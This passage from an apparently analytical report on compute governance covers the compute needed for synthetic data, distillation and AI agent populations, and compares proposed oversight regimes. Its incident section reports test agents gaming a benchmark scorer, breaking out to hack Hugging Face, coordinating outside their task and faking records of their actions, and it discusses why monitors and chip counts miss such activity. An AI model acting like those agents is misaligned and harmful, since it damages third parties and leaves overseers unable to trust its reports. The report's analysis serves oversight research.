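A small operator would not quite reach the customer rate. At one byte per parameter, R1 does not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on an eight-chip H100 server, so the minimum is about 16 chips. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, but different requests use different ones. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large batch therefore uses nearly all the parameters, and that running R1 efficiently takes many simultaneous requests and more than one server.

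Someone generating data can fill large batches without any other users by sending thousands of questions at once. Nobody is waiting for a quick reply, so they can also accept slower responses, which greatly increases throughput per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and a peak of 1,376 across all the settings tested. These rates apparently count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

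All of R1-Zero's training used about 2 per cent of the 180,000 chip-days in the earlier example of 2,000 chips running for three months. Training runs have probably grown since early 2025. A run with a hundred times as many attempts as R1-Zero's would need about 23,000 H100e-days of generation at the customer rate, or 23 days on 1,000 chips. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, the whole run would need 420,000 H100e-days, more than twice the amount in the example. Whether bulk generation at the frontier needs a large aggregation of chips therefore depends heavily on how busy the operator keeps them.

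### Generating data on scattered machines

Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for training AI on dispersed computers, has tested whether the chips need to be in one place. In February 2025, contributors around the world used its software to produce two million answers from R1. Its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) presents these as the largest open reasoning dataset generated from that model. The *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that in a larger project that summer, 1,253 GPUs joined over three days and produced four million reasoning traces (a model's written working and answer). A newer version of R1 answered the hardest questions, and three smaller models attempted every task to show developers how difficult it was.

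The contributors were not all hobbyists. They supplied 92 servers with eight H100 or H200 chips each, which made up 736 of the 1,253 GPUs, along with many gaming cards. Renting those 736 chips for the full three days at $3.49 an hour each would cost about $185,000. The project shows that the chips can be spread across many places, but not that hobbyists' computers could have done the same work.

Prime Intellect's software can also split one copy of a model into stages and put each stage on a different machine. The first machine does its part of the calculation for a token and sends the intermediate result to the next. R1 could run on one server with eight H200s or be split between two servers with eight smaller chips each. Sending results over the network for every token slows each answer, so the software groups machines that are close to one another. For bulk data, slow answers matter little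 as long as many are in progress at once.

Strangers who contribute might cheat by running a cheaper model, so each machine sends a compact record of its internal calculations with its answers. A trusted computer recalculates a sample to see whether the record matches. Checking took a median of one twenty-fifth as much computation as generating the answer again. Prime Intellect counted 37 false alarms among the four million traces.

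Reinforcement learning is harder to spread across scattered machines because they need the latest parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues at Prime Intellect tried doing so over two weeks in 2025. Contributors' machines generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and one trusted cluster used the attempts to update a model with 32 billion parameters. After each update, the cluster sent out 62 gigabytes of new parameters, which took an average of 14 minutes to reach the machines. The machines kept generating attempts in the meantime, so their attempts came from a version of the model at least two steps old. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using attempts up to four steps old did not measurably harm training.

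The contributors' machines did about 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster. One reason is that the team discarded questions on which all 16 attempts had the same result and requested more until it had a full batch. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise as tasks get harder, since a model that usually fails needs many attempts to produce one success. They think this could make the approach workable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they have tested only 32 billion.

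The resulting model was barely better than its starting point, the open-weight QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8 per cent against 76.6 on the 2024 mathematics competition, 64.9 against 64.8 on the 2025 one, and 67.8 against 66.1 on programming problems. It was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. The experiment is good evidence that dispersed machines can supply the attempts, but weak evidence that a dispersed project could produce a leading model.

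Both projects kept central direction. Prime Intellect's own servers assigned the tasks, tracked the machines and sent out the parameters, although the company plans to replace these servers with a peer-to-peer system. Baker and colleagues' definition of a large collection requires one entity to control the chips. In these projects, many owners could withdraw their chips at any moment, but one company decided what all the chips computed. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, most of them by online pseudonym, so the owners would be harder to find than the company.

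### Data from another company's model

A developer can also generate data without its own chips by sending the questions to a commercial model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

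| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | What the requests sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of a computer, image recognition | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
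| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted MiniMax's product plans |

These are one competitor's claims about others. Anthropic listed its kinds of evidence, including internet addresses and confirmation from unnamed industry partners, but did not include the records. It also has a stake in the policy debate, since it supports export controls on chips and presented the campaigns as an argument for them. The Hacker News (2026) called the extraction illegal, and Fortune (2026) wrote of an alleged violation of corporate law. Anthropic itself alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate when developers apply it to their own models.

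In a 2025 paper written about an earlier model and before this accusation, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek state that some of the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say DeepSeek collected these pages unintentionally through ordinary crawling. If so, some distillation requires no account, because users post the models' answers online.

If Anthropic's numbers are right, the average account made about 700 requests. At 5,000 tokens each, that would be 3.5 million tokens, which one H100e would process in about two hours at the rate implied by Epoch's figures for OpenAI. All the exchanges together would take about 2,000 H100e-days, a small amount for a large provider. A per-customer compute limit would miss accounts of this size, which resemble ordinary heavy users. This is the "structuring" problem that Heim and colleagues described,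 but spread over thousands of accounts.

Anthropic said it noticed the campaigns through their content and coordination. Hundreds of accounts together sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the accounts in that campaign moved nearly half their traffic to it within a day.

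The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their value. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that laboratories also collect tasks for their own models to practise on. A developer can have its model attempt one such task many times on its own chips. If the task is well made and reliably scored, it can keep providing training data for as long as the model sometimes fails it, whereas an answer gives the model one example to copy.

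### What published successes leave out

All these costs come from projects that worked well enough to publish. DeepSeek's total of $294,000 for R1's reasoning training covers only H800 chips, so it excludes the earlier tests that Guo and colleagues say they ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. It also excludes pre-training the base model, which took about 18 times as much chip time as the reasoning training. Epoch thinks that getting a good base model is most of the difficulty in making this kind of reinforcement learning work.

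Companies' accounts give some idea of the missing share. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before going public. Both companies, like OpenAI in the estimate cited earlier, used most of their research computing for work other than the final training of released models. Epoch reasoned that companies catching up with the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can learn from others. MiniMax's figures fit this but Z.ai's do not, and Epoch calls the evidence inconclusive.

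Jaghouar and colleagues are unusually frank about failures. In their preliminary runs, the model's output became more random after about 150 steps, and every run collapsed soon afterwards. Limiting the size of each update delayed the collapses but did not rule them out. A software feature meant to speed up training caused other collapses until the team turned it off. A less experienced group might have used many times the published amount of computing before it had a working run, so the computing reported for successful projects is a lower bound on what a newcomer needs.

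These reports may also omit covert generation, since a group that generates data secretly has no reason to publish and Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected. Neither kind of report shows how often dispersed or covert generation succeeds.

### Whether to watch the training step instead

Since generation is easy to spread across many sites, a regulator might prefer to look for the training that uses the data. Training needs closely linked chips and leaves one operator with a new model. Proposed agreements that limit training rely on this, but the size of the training run varies enormously.

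Training a student model by distillation can take very little compute. Epoch counts six operations per parameter for each training token and assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed during training. On those assumptions, three passes over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of examples would take 80 to 190 H100e-days for a model with 32 billion parameters, less than the 210 that DeepSeek used to create the data. One server with eight H100s could finish in 10 to 24 days. A modest campaign would therefore need only one server of the advanced chips that Anthropic argued distillation at scale requires. The compute needed grows with the amount of data and the size of the student model, and reinforcement learning on extracted tasks would add much more.

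In reinforcement learning, the training step may be the smaller part of the computation. In Jaghouar and colleagues' project, the trusted cluster that ran this step did less than a fifth of the total. Only that cluster collected all the attempts and held the newest model, but a regulator searching for large amounts of computing would have found the contributors' machines more easily if they had all been in one place.

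Pre-training is much easier to detect. Epoch estimates that R1's base model was trained on 2,048 H800 chips for 55 days, which is still at or just below Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips over multiple months. But DeepSeek published the parameters, so nobody has to repeat that run. Jaghouar and colleagues likewise started from a published model and needed no pre-training. A rule based on monitoring training would therefore apply mainly to developers who pre-train their own models.

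When someone collects data from a closed model, the model's provider is better placed to detect it than an observer of chips, because the provider can read the requests. Anthropic said it detected the campaign it attributes to MiniMax while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

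## Incidents and deployments observed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A year earlier, a group of spies had used Anthropic's models to break into companies and government agencies. Both attacks ran on large providers' systems, as do the many agents that AI companies now use for their own research.

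### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's investigation, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

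The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one particular flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a short piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do. From 7 July it launched at least tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, and let many run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest, as far as METR could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

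Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied them all with software, and on 8 July they began leaving messages there. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board.

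The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, although OpenAI had not included it and they could have cheated successfully right away. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tests so that the others could learn from the results.

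The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal files, and hundreds of others switched to helping it. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Within 13 hours the agents had gone from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several places. They ran code on 41 of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

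About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that were established on the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, although METR found that they recognised it was outside their task. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

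### Whether it took hundreds of agents

METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The milestones it lists concern the scorer more than Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions at Hugging Face to a single instance of the research model, although agents were sharing credentials and methods throughout.

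A large population also gives more chances for one agent to break in. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 per cent with 700 agents and 1 per cent with ten. Someone with ten agents could reach the same 50 per cent by running 70 rounds, unless the target fixes the weakness in the meantime. This advantage therefore depends mainly on the total amount of work, and a patient operator with few chips can get most of it.

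How long each agent works also matters. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board. In an evaluation it built afterwards, it also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software. The agents that did the damage had fewer restraints than the ones customers use, which fits Sastry and colleagues' concern about models that companies deploy only internally.

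### How much computing the attack used

OpenAI removed the agents' exact budgets from METR's account as confidential, so their chip use can only be estimated. At the earlier rates, 1,200 agents would use roughly 90 to 500 H100e, including reading. The agents that Zhou and colleagues ran used more compute, about three-quarters of a chip each if list prices reflect costs, or 900 chips for 1,200 agents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 480,000 H100e of inference chips in 2025. The agents on the board would have used between 0.02% and 0.2% of that, and the fleet has probably grown since.

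The length of the transcripts allows a rough check. METR describes most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens. This check assumes that they averaged 10 million tokens and that the agents wrote every token.

1,200 agents × 10 million tokens = 12 billion tokens

12 billion tokens ÷ 40 million tokens per H100e per day = 300 H100e-days

Over five days, that is 60 H100e, or about 120 to 660 with the same correction for reading, so the two methods roughly agree. If the true average was ten times longer, the agents would still have used at most about 1.4 per cent of the fleet. Both methods treat all 1,200 agents as running for the whole period, although many joined on 10 or 11 July and many stopped on the 12th.

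The attack probably added almost nothing to OpenAI's chip use, so a meter on the data centre would have read about the same without it. OpenAI had already given each agent a budget for its test, and an agent that ignored the message board would have kept using that budget on its task.

The evaluation as a whole was far larger. If 30,000 agents ran at once, they would have needed between 2,200 and 12,000 H100e, or 22,000 if each used as much compute as Zhou and colleagues' agents. That could reach Baker and colleagues' threshold of several thousand chips for large-scale deployment, but their definition also requires the deployment to last months, and the evaluation lasted days. If 30,000 agents ran at once, a little over 2 per cent of them attacked Hugging Face.

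### Who noticed, and how

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a separate break-in, in which agents had entered part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Some of those agents were running on a different internal model. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

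OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic to the software service that it failed, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weakness and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the messages between agents were.

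Staff at the two companies detected scans, unusual account activity, stolen credentials and an outage, none of which involved the number of chips in use. The outage was the closest to a sign of scale, but the system that failed under the load was a store of software packages.

OpenAI has since extended a system in which models read agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Staff also have to act on an alert. On 27 June the alert led them to the right evaluation, but the evaluation continued.

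Analyzing what agents do also takes inference. METR's team used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits over six days of analysis. Renting 90 to 500 H100s for five days would cost between $38,000 and $210,000 at the price Zhou and colleagues used. The two figures are not strictly comparable because credits include the seller's margin, but analyzing the incident may well have taken more inference than causing it.

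### An espionage campaign that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier campaign that people directed, unlike the incident at OpenAI, where the agents acted on their own. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude models against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

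Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 such tasks at a time. Twenty-five agents need between two and ten H100e at the rates above, so a campaign that kept 1,000 H100e busy would need 100 to 500 supervisors. GTG-1002 would have run short of people to supervise the agents long before it ran short of chips. The group also had to check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

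Anthropic did not disclose how many agents ran or how much compute they used. It reported peaks of thousands of requests, arriving at several per second. If the peak was ten requests per second and Claude wrote 500 tokens in reply to each, the campaign used 20 to 120 H100e at its busiest, including the compute for reading input. An estimate based on the number of targets is lower. One attempt on AISI's simulated network took one to five H100-days, so 30 attempts of that size would take 30 to 150 H100-days, or 3 to 15 H100s for ten days. Real networks differ from the simulation, and Claude may have given up on some targets early.

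On any of these figures, the campaign was too small to stand out among a large provider's customers, and an outsider who could see only Anthropic's total chip use could not have detected it. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them and notified targets.

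### Agents in a government's tests and in a company's research

AISI's *Incident report: Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, published in August 2026, records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. If each run used about as much compute as an attempt on the simulated network, all 122 would have taken between 120 and 600 H100-days, or roughly 20 to 90 chips running for a week. The share of runs affected, 8 per cent, will depend on the models, the tests and what AISI counts as unsanctioned. But at anything close to that rate, an operator running only a few dozen agents on similar work should expect some of them to exceed their instructions.

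The largest population of agents was on Anthropic's main internal research platform. The company reported in September 2026 that the platform ran roughly 30,000 agents at once. By the same arithmetic as for the ExploitGym evaluation, those agents need between 2,200 and 22,000 H100e. Unlike the two attacks, this deployment is large enough to meet Baker and colleagues' definition by itself, if Anthropic sustains it for months.

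It also allows a test of the earlier conversion from tokens to labour. At the earlier rate of 17 tokens a second, or three researcher-days a day for each agent, 30,000 agents should equal 90,000 researchers, about nine times Epoch AI's count of the frontier companies' staff. According to measurements that Chan and colleagues take from Anthropic, however, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If the agents had added the labour of 90,000 researchers, people should have been responsible for only a very small share of the work.

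Several things could explain the gap. Agents may spend most of their time waiting, as the four agents in Zhou and colleagues' project did, in which case they also use fewer chips than the estimate assumes. Some may fail or repeat one another's work. Anthropic's share may also measure something other than the amount of labour, since it counts only work that agents completed with little help. Whatever the cause, 17 tokens a second per agent is better read as the rate the chips could support than as the rate the agents produce.

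If every agent had eight GPUs for experiments, as in Zhou and colleagues' project, 30,000 agents would need 240,000 more GPUs. But many of Anthropic's agents probably write code or analyse results and need few GPUs beyond those that run the model.

### Covering a facility and noticing a workload

A regime *covers* a facility if its rules apply to the place or the operator. It *detects* a workload if something it measures changes when the workload begins. The agents in the table below all ran on systems that a regime for large aggregations of compute would cover. The table compares them all with OpenAI's 480,000 H100e, which is only a reference point in Anthropic's case.

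| Case | Agents | Duration | Estimated chips for the agents | Share of 480,000 H100e | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | 5 days | 90 to 900, OpenAI's | 0.02 to 0.2% | Hugging Face |
| GTG-1002 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3 to 120, behind Anthropic's service | Under 0.03% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research platform | 30,000 at once | Routine use | 2,200 to 22,000, behind Anthropic's platform | 0.5 to 5% | Anthropic's own count |

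Inspectors with the 2 per cent margin of error in the earlier example would miss both attacks at a site with 100,000 chips. They could notice 900 chips only at a site with fewer than 45,000, and 90 chips only at a site with fewer than 4,500. Better instruments would have helped with GTG-1002, which added its requests to Anthropic's normal traffic, but not with the Hugging Face attack, because those agents were using chips that OpenAI had already set aside for them.

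The speed of attacks is another difficulty. The agents at OpenAI took about five days from the first message on their main board to the end of the attack, and most of the damage came in the last two or three. An operator that reports its chip use monthly or quarterly would report the chips used in such an attack long after it ended.

A workload the size of Anthropic's research platform could show up in totals, but an observer would still have to distinguish it from customer use. Thirty thousand research agents put the same kind of load on the same kind of chips as a few million customers do. Chan and colleagues expect that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it, because companies use new systems internally first. They say that current reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to report.

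Coverage still had some value in both attacks. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and had halted all training and inference with the research model by 25 July. It could do this because it controlled every copy. OpenAI also held the transcripts METR used to reconstruct what had happened. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts for the same reason. An authority that knows who runs a large facility knows whom to ask for information and whom to order to stop, once someone notices a problem. In these two cases, the problems were noticed by a victim and by a provider reading its own traffic.

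### What the disclosures leave out

Operators choose what they publish, and OpenAI set the scope of METR's outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July but saw almost nothing from before 7 July. Both periods exclude the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July. METR also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled its own investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, though METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

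The evidence has weaknesses. METR's team had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The team caught several of these agents' mistakes and expects that others remain. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked some of the record of their own actions. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out better ones that it had missed.

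METR's investigation was also narrower than the kind it had called for in a post the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. In the post, METR wanted independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs had taught agents to misbehave, and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

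Some of what is public depended on luck. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, announced it and kept records that contained the name of an OpenAI server. Victims cannot announce attacks they don't notice. Chan and colleagues point to further disclosures by Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI from July to September 2026, about agents in cybersecurity tests. These organisations were examining such tests closely by then, and agents doing other work may have had less scrutiny.

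Each AI provider can see deliberate misuse only among its own customers. In its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic says it had only "visibility into Claude usage" and could only suppose that attackers use other companies' models in similar ways. Its later findings suggest that GTG-1002 was one of many misuse operations. Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software, lists related reports on its page for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and attaches 37 GTG codes to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The codes alone don't show how large the operations were or how many Anthropic missed.

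A person who runs an open-weight model on private or rented hardware has no model provider to log the prompts, ban the account or preserve the transcripts. The victim may detect the intrusion but sees only commands arriving over the internet, which look much the same whether they come from a person, a model in a large data centre or a model on three rented servers. Providers' disclosures therefore can't show how much misuse runs on small hardware, or whether any does.

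## What regimes that watch only large aggregations would see

Some researchers have drafted rules that would let governments look for dangerous uses of AI themselves instead of relying on what operators publish. The drafts' thresholds range from 16 chips to several thousand, and most of the drafts regulate inference more lightly than training.

### How four proposals treat inference

Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of chips in use for months. They propose no particular limit on inference, but describe how states could check each other's compliance with whatever rules they adopt, such as a rule that developers must test a model before deploying it widely. Their scope excludes small deployments and small uses within large ones. For example, inspectors might verify that 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data complied with a rule, but not necessarily that all of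 it did. By that standard, a company's deployment could pass inspection while several hundred of its agents were attacking another company.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities until it can be made safe. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would register clusters above 16 H100e, approve and monitor training runs of more than 10^22 operations, and prohibit runs of more than 10^24. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. If chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of that speed in training, as Epoch AI assumes, the runs would take three to seven weeks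 and six to thirteen years respectively.

The draft sets no such limits on inference with existing models, because Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications". They count cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks of AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. They published the draft in November 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If the same rules took effect in late 2026, the existing models would include at least two that can complete the attack.

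An operator could also run strong models without registering. The rule counts computing speed, but inference often depends more on memory. Sixteen H200s are about as fast as sixteen H100s, and each has 141 gigabytes of memory, enough in total to hold the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4-Pro at one byte per parameter. In a registered cluster, monitors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. A criminal using a published model there would pass that check, so monitors would need to look more closely to notice the crime.

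Anthony Aguirre is unusual in proposing a limit on the rate of inference. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests capping an AI system at 10^20 operations a second. He would also cap the total computation behind any output, including training, at 10^27 operations. Companies would have to report models that exceeded 10^18 operations a second or 10^25 in total, at first through quarterly estimates. At an H100's rated speed, about 1,000 chips would reach the reporting rate and about 100,000 would reach the cap.

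Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and they would hardly constrain a workforce of agents. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 is 10^25 operations a day, or about 1.2 × 10^20 a second, so one system could be almost as large as all of those chips combined and still comply. The 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident probably needed fewer than 1,000 chips, below even the reporting threshold. It is also unclear what counts as one system. Aguirre describes it as connected neural networks and other software, which might include agents that share a message board but probably not copies that answer separate customers.

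Below the caps, Aguirre relies mainly on legal liability and licensing. He would let developers seek exemption from the strictest liability for systems that use little compute, so he too treats small scale as a sign of lower risk. But he concedes that compute is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, and that some powerful and dangerous systems might fall within his limits.

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would trace existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit. The forecasters expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and assume that a rival hides the rest. The scenario has 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029,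 so the missing 1.5 per cent would be 3 million H100e, six times as many as the scenario's covert project has.

Plan A goes further than the other proposals on inference, since it would monitor the work itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, reports that under the plan companies could devote at most 100,000 H100e worldwide to consumer services that keep no record of what users write, and only with comparatively weak models. A further 100 million H100e could offer partial privacy, and the largest tier, of up to 100 billion, would offer none. At the central rate calculated earlier, 100,000 H100e could run 2.7 million agents, so the restriction to weak models would limit what people could do in private more than the cap on chips.

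| Proposal | Size at which the rules start | Limit on inference | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips for months | Whatever states agree | Small deployments, and small uses within large ones |
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100e | None comparable for existing models | Clusters of up to 16 H100e |
| Aguirre | Reports from 10^18 operations a second | 10^20 operations a second per system | Systems below the reporting line |
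| Plan A | All specialised AI chips that auditors can find | Monitored workloads, with a cap on private use | Hidden chips, consumer devices and existing open-weight models |

### Chips, totals and workloads

Regulators could count each operator's chips, add up the computation an operator or customer uses over time, or inspect workloads to see which model ran and what it did. The table applies these methods to the four uses, based on the evidence reported so far.

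| Use | Concentration it needs | Counting chips | Totalling compute used | Inspecting workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent populations | Common control of the agents; total scale only for very large populations; no co-location | Shows who could run a very large population | Shows large, lasting deployments, unless customer traffic masks them | Can reveal them at inspected sites |
| Automated AI research | Common control; also total scale and co-location if experiments must approach frontier size, which is unsettled | Shows who could run frontier-scale experiments, but misses research on small models | Shows large programmes, but not whether the work is research | Can reveal it at inspected sites |
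| Synthetic data | Central direction; moderate total compute, which can be spread over time; no co-location | Misses slow or scattered generation | Works only if someone adds up many owners or accounts | Can reveal it where someone reads the requests |
| Individual misuse | None | Misses it | Misses it | Can reveal it only at a provider or an inspected site |

A large operator's chip count shows what the operator could do, but not what its chips are doing. Regulators can use the count to decide which operators to inspect first.

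Limits on total computing work better for synthetic data generation than limits on chip count, because an operator with few chips can generate the same data by running them longer. But a regulator would have to set the limit very low to catch a run the size of R1-Zero's, and many ordinary companies use that much computing. When 24,000 accounts or hundreds of volunteers share the work, no single customer's total is large.

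Of the three methods, only inspection can reveal all four uses, and it works only where inspectors have access. Inspectors need the chip count to know where to go. A regime that only counts chips would therefore produce a list of places where dangerous uses might occur, and one that also inspects them would still miss sites too small to be listed.

### Verification methods and small deployments

Baker and colleagues examine six verification methods, of which only two, network taps and security features in the chips, might reach small deployments. The last row of the table combines the three methods that depend on people.

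| Method | How it works | Small deployments | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected logs of what they run | Might work | Unsolved technical problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Might work | Developers have yet to build and test suitable devices |
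| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors estimate a site's total computing and check that the declared work accounts for it | Probably would not work | Small uses disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies | People reveal or discover undeclared work | Probably would not work | Few people need to know about a small deployment |

Chip features and taps can provide the code and data of a job of any size. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip features could keep a frontier model contained. Its developer would encrypt every copy so that only chips with the security features could decrypt it, and those chips would report how people used it. Unmonitored copies could not run unless someone obtained the unencrypted parameters. This would not help with an open-weight model, which anyone can already run on chips without such features. Taps would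 also record less about a small model. A model that fits on one chip exchanges nothing with other chips as it runs, so a tap between chips would record at most the text going in and out.

Sensors and human sources have the opposite weakness, in that they can miss operations that use few chips or involve few people. Someone running 12 chips at a site with 100,000 would add about 0.01 per cent to the site's computing, far below the 2 per cent error in the earlier example. People can report an operation only if they know about it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents acted without human accomplices, and staff at OpenAI did not understand what was happening until it was over, so interviews in mid-July would have revealed little. Scher and colleagues plan to verify their ban on dangerous AI research partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which might work for a large laboratory but less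 well for a few people directing agents on 32 chips, as in the Athanor project.

The methods that might reach small deployments also need the most development. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent chip features, taps and sensors until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, but they work best for large activities. A regime that started soon would therefore depend mostly on them, whatever size of deployment its rules specified.

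### Why totals may be too coarse

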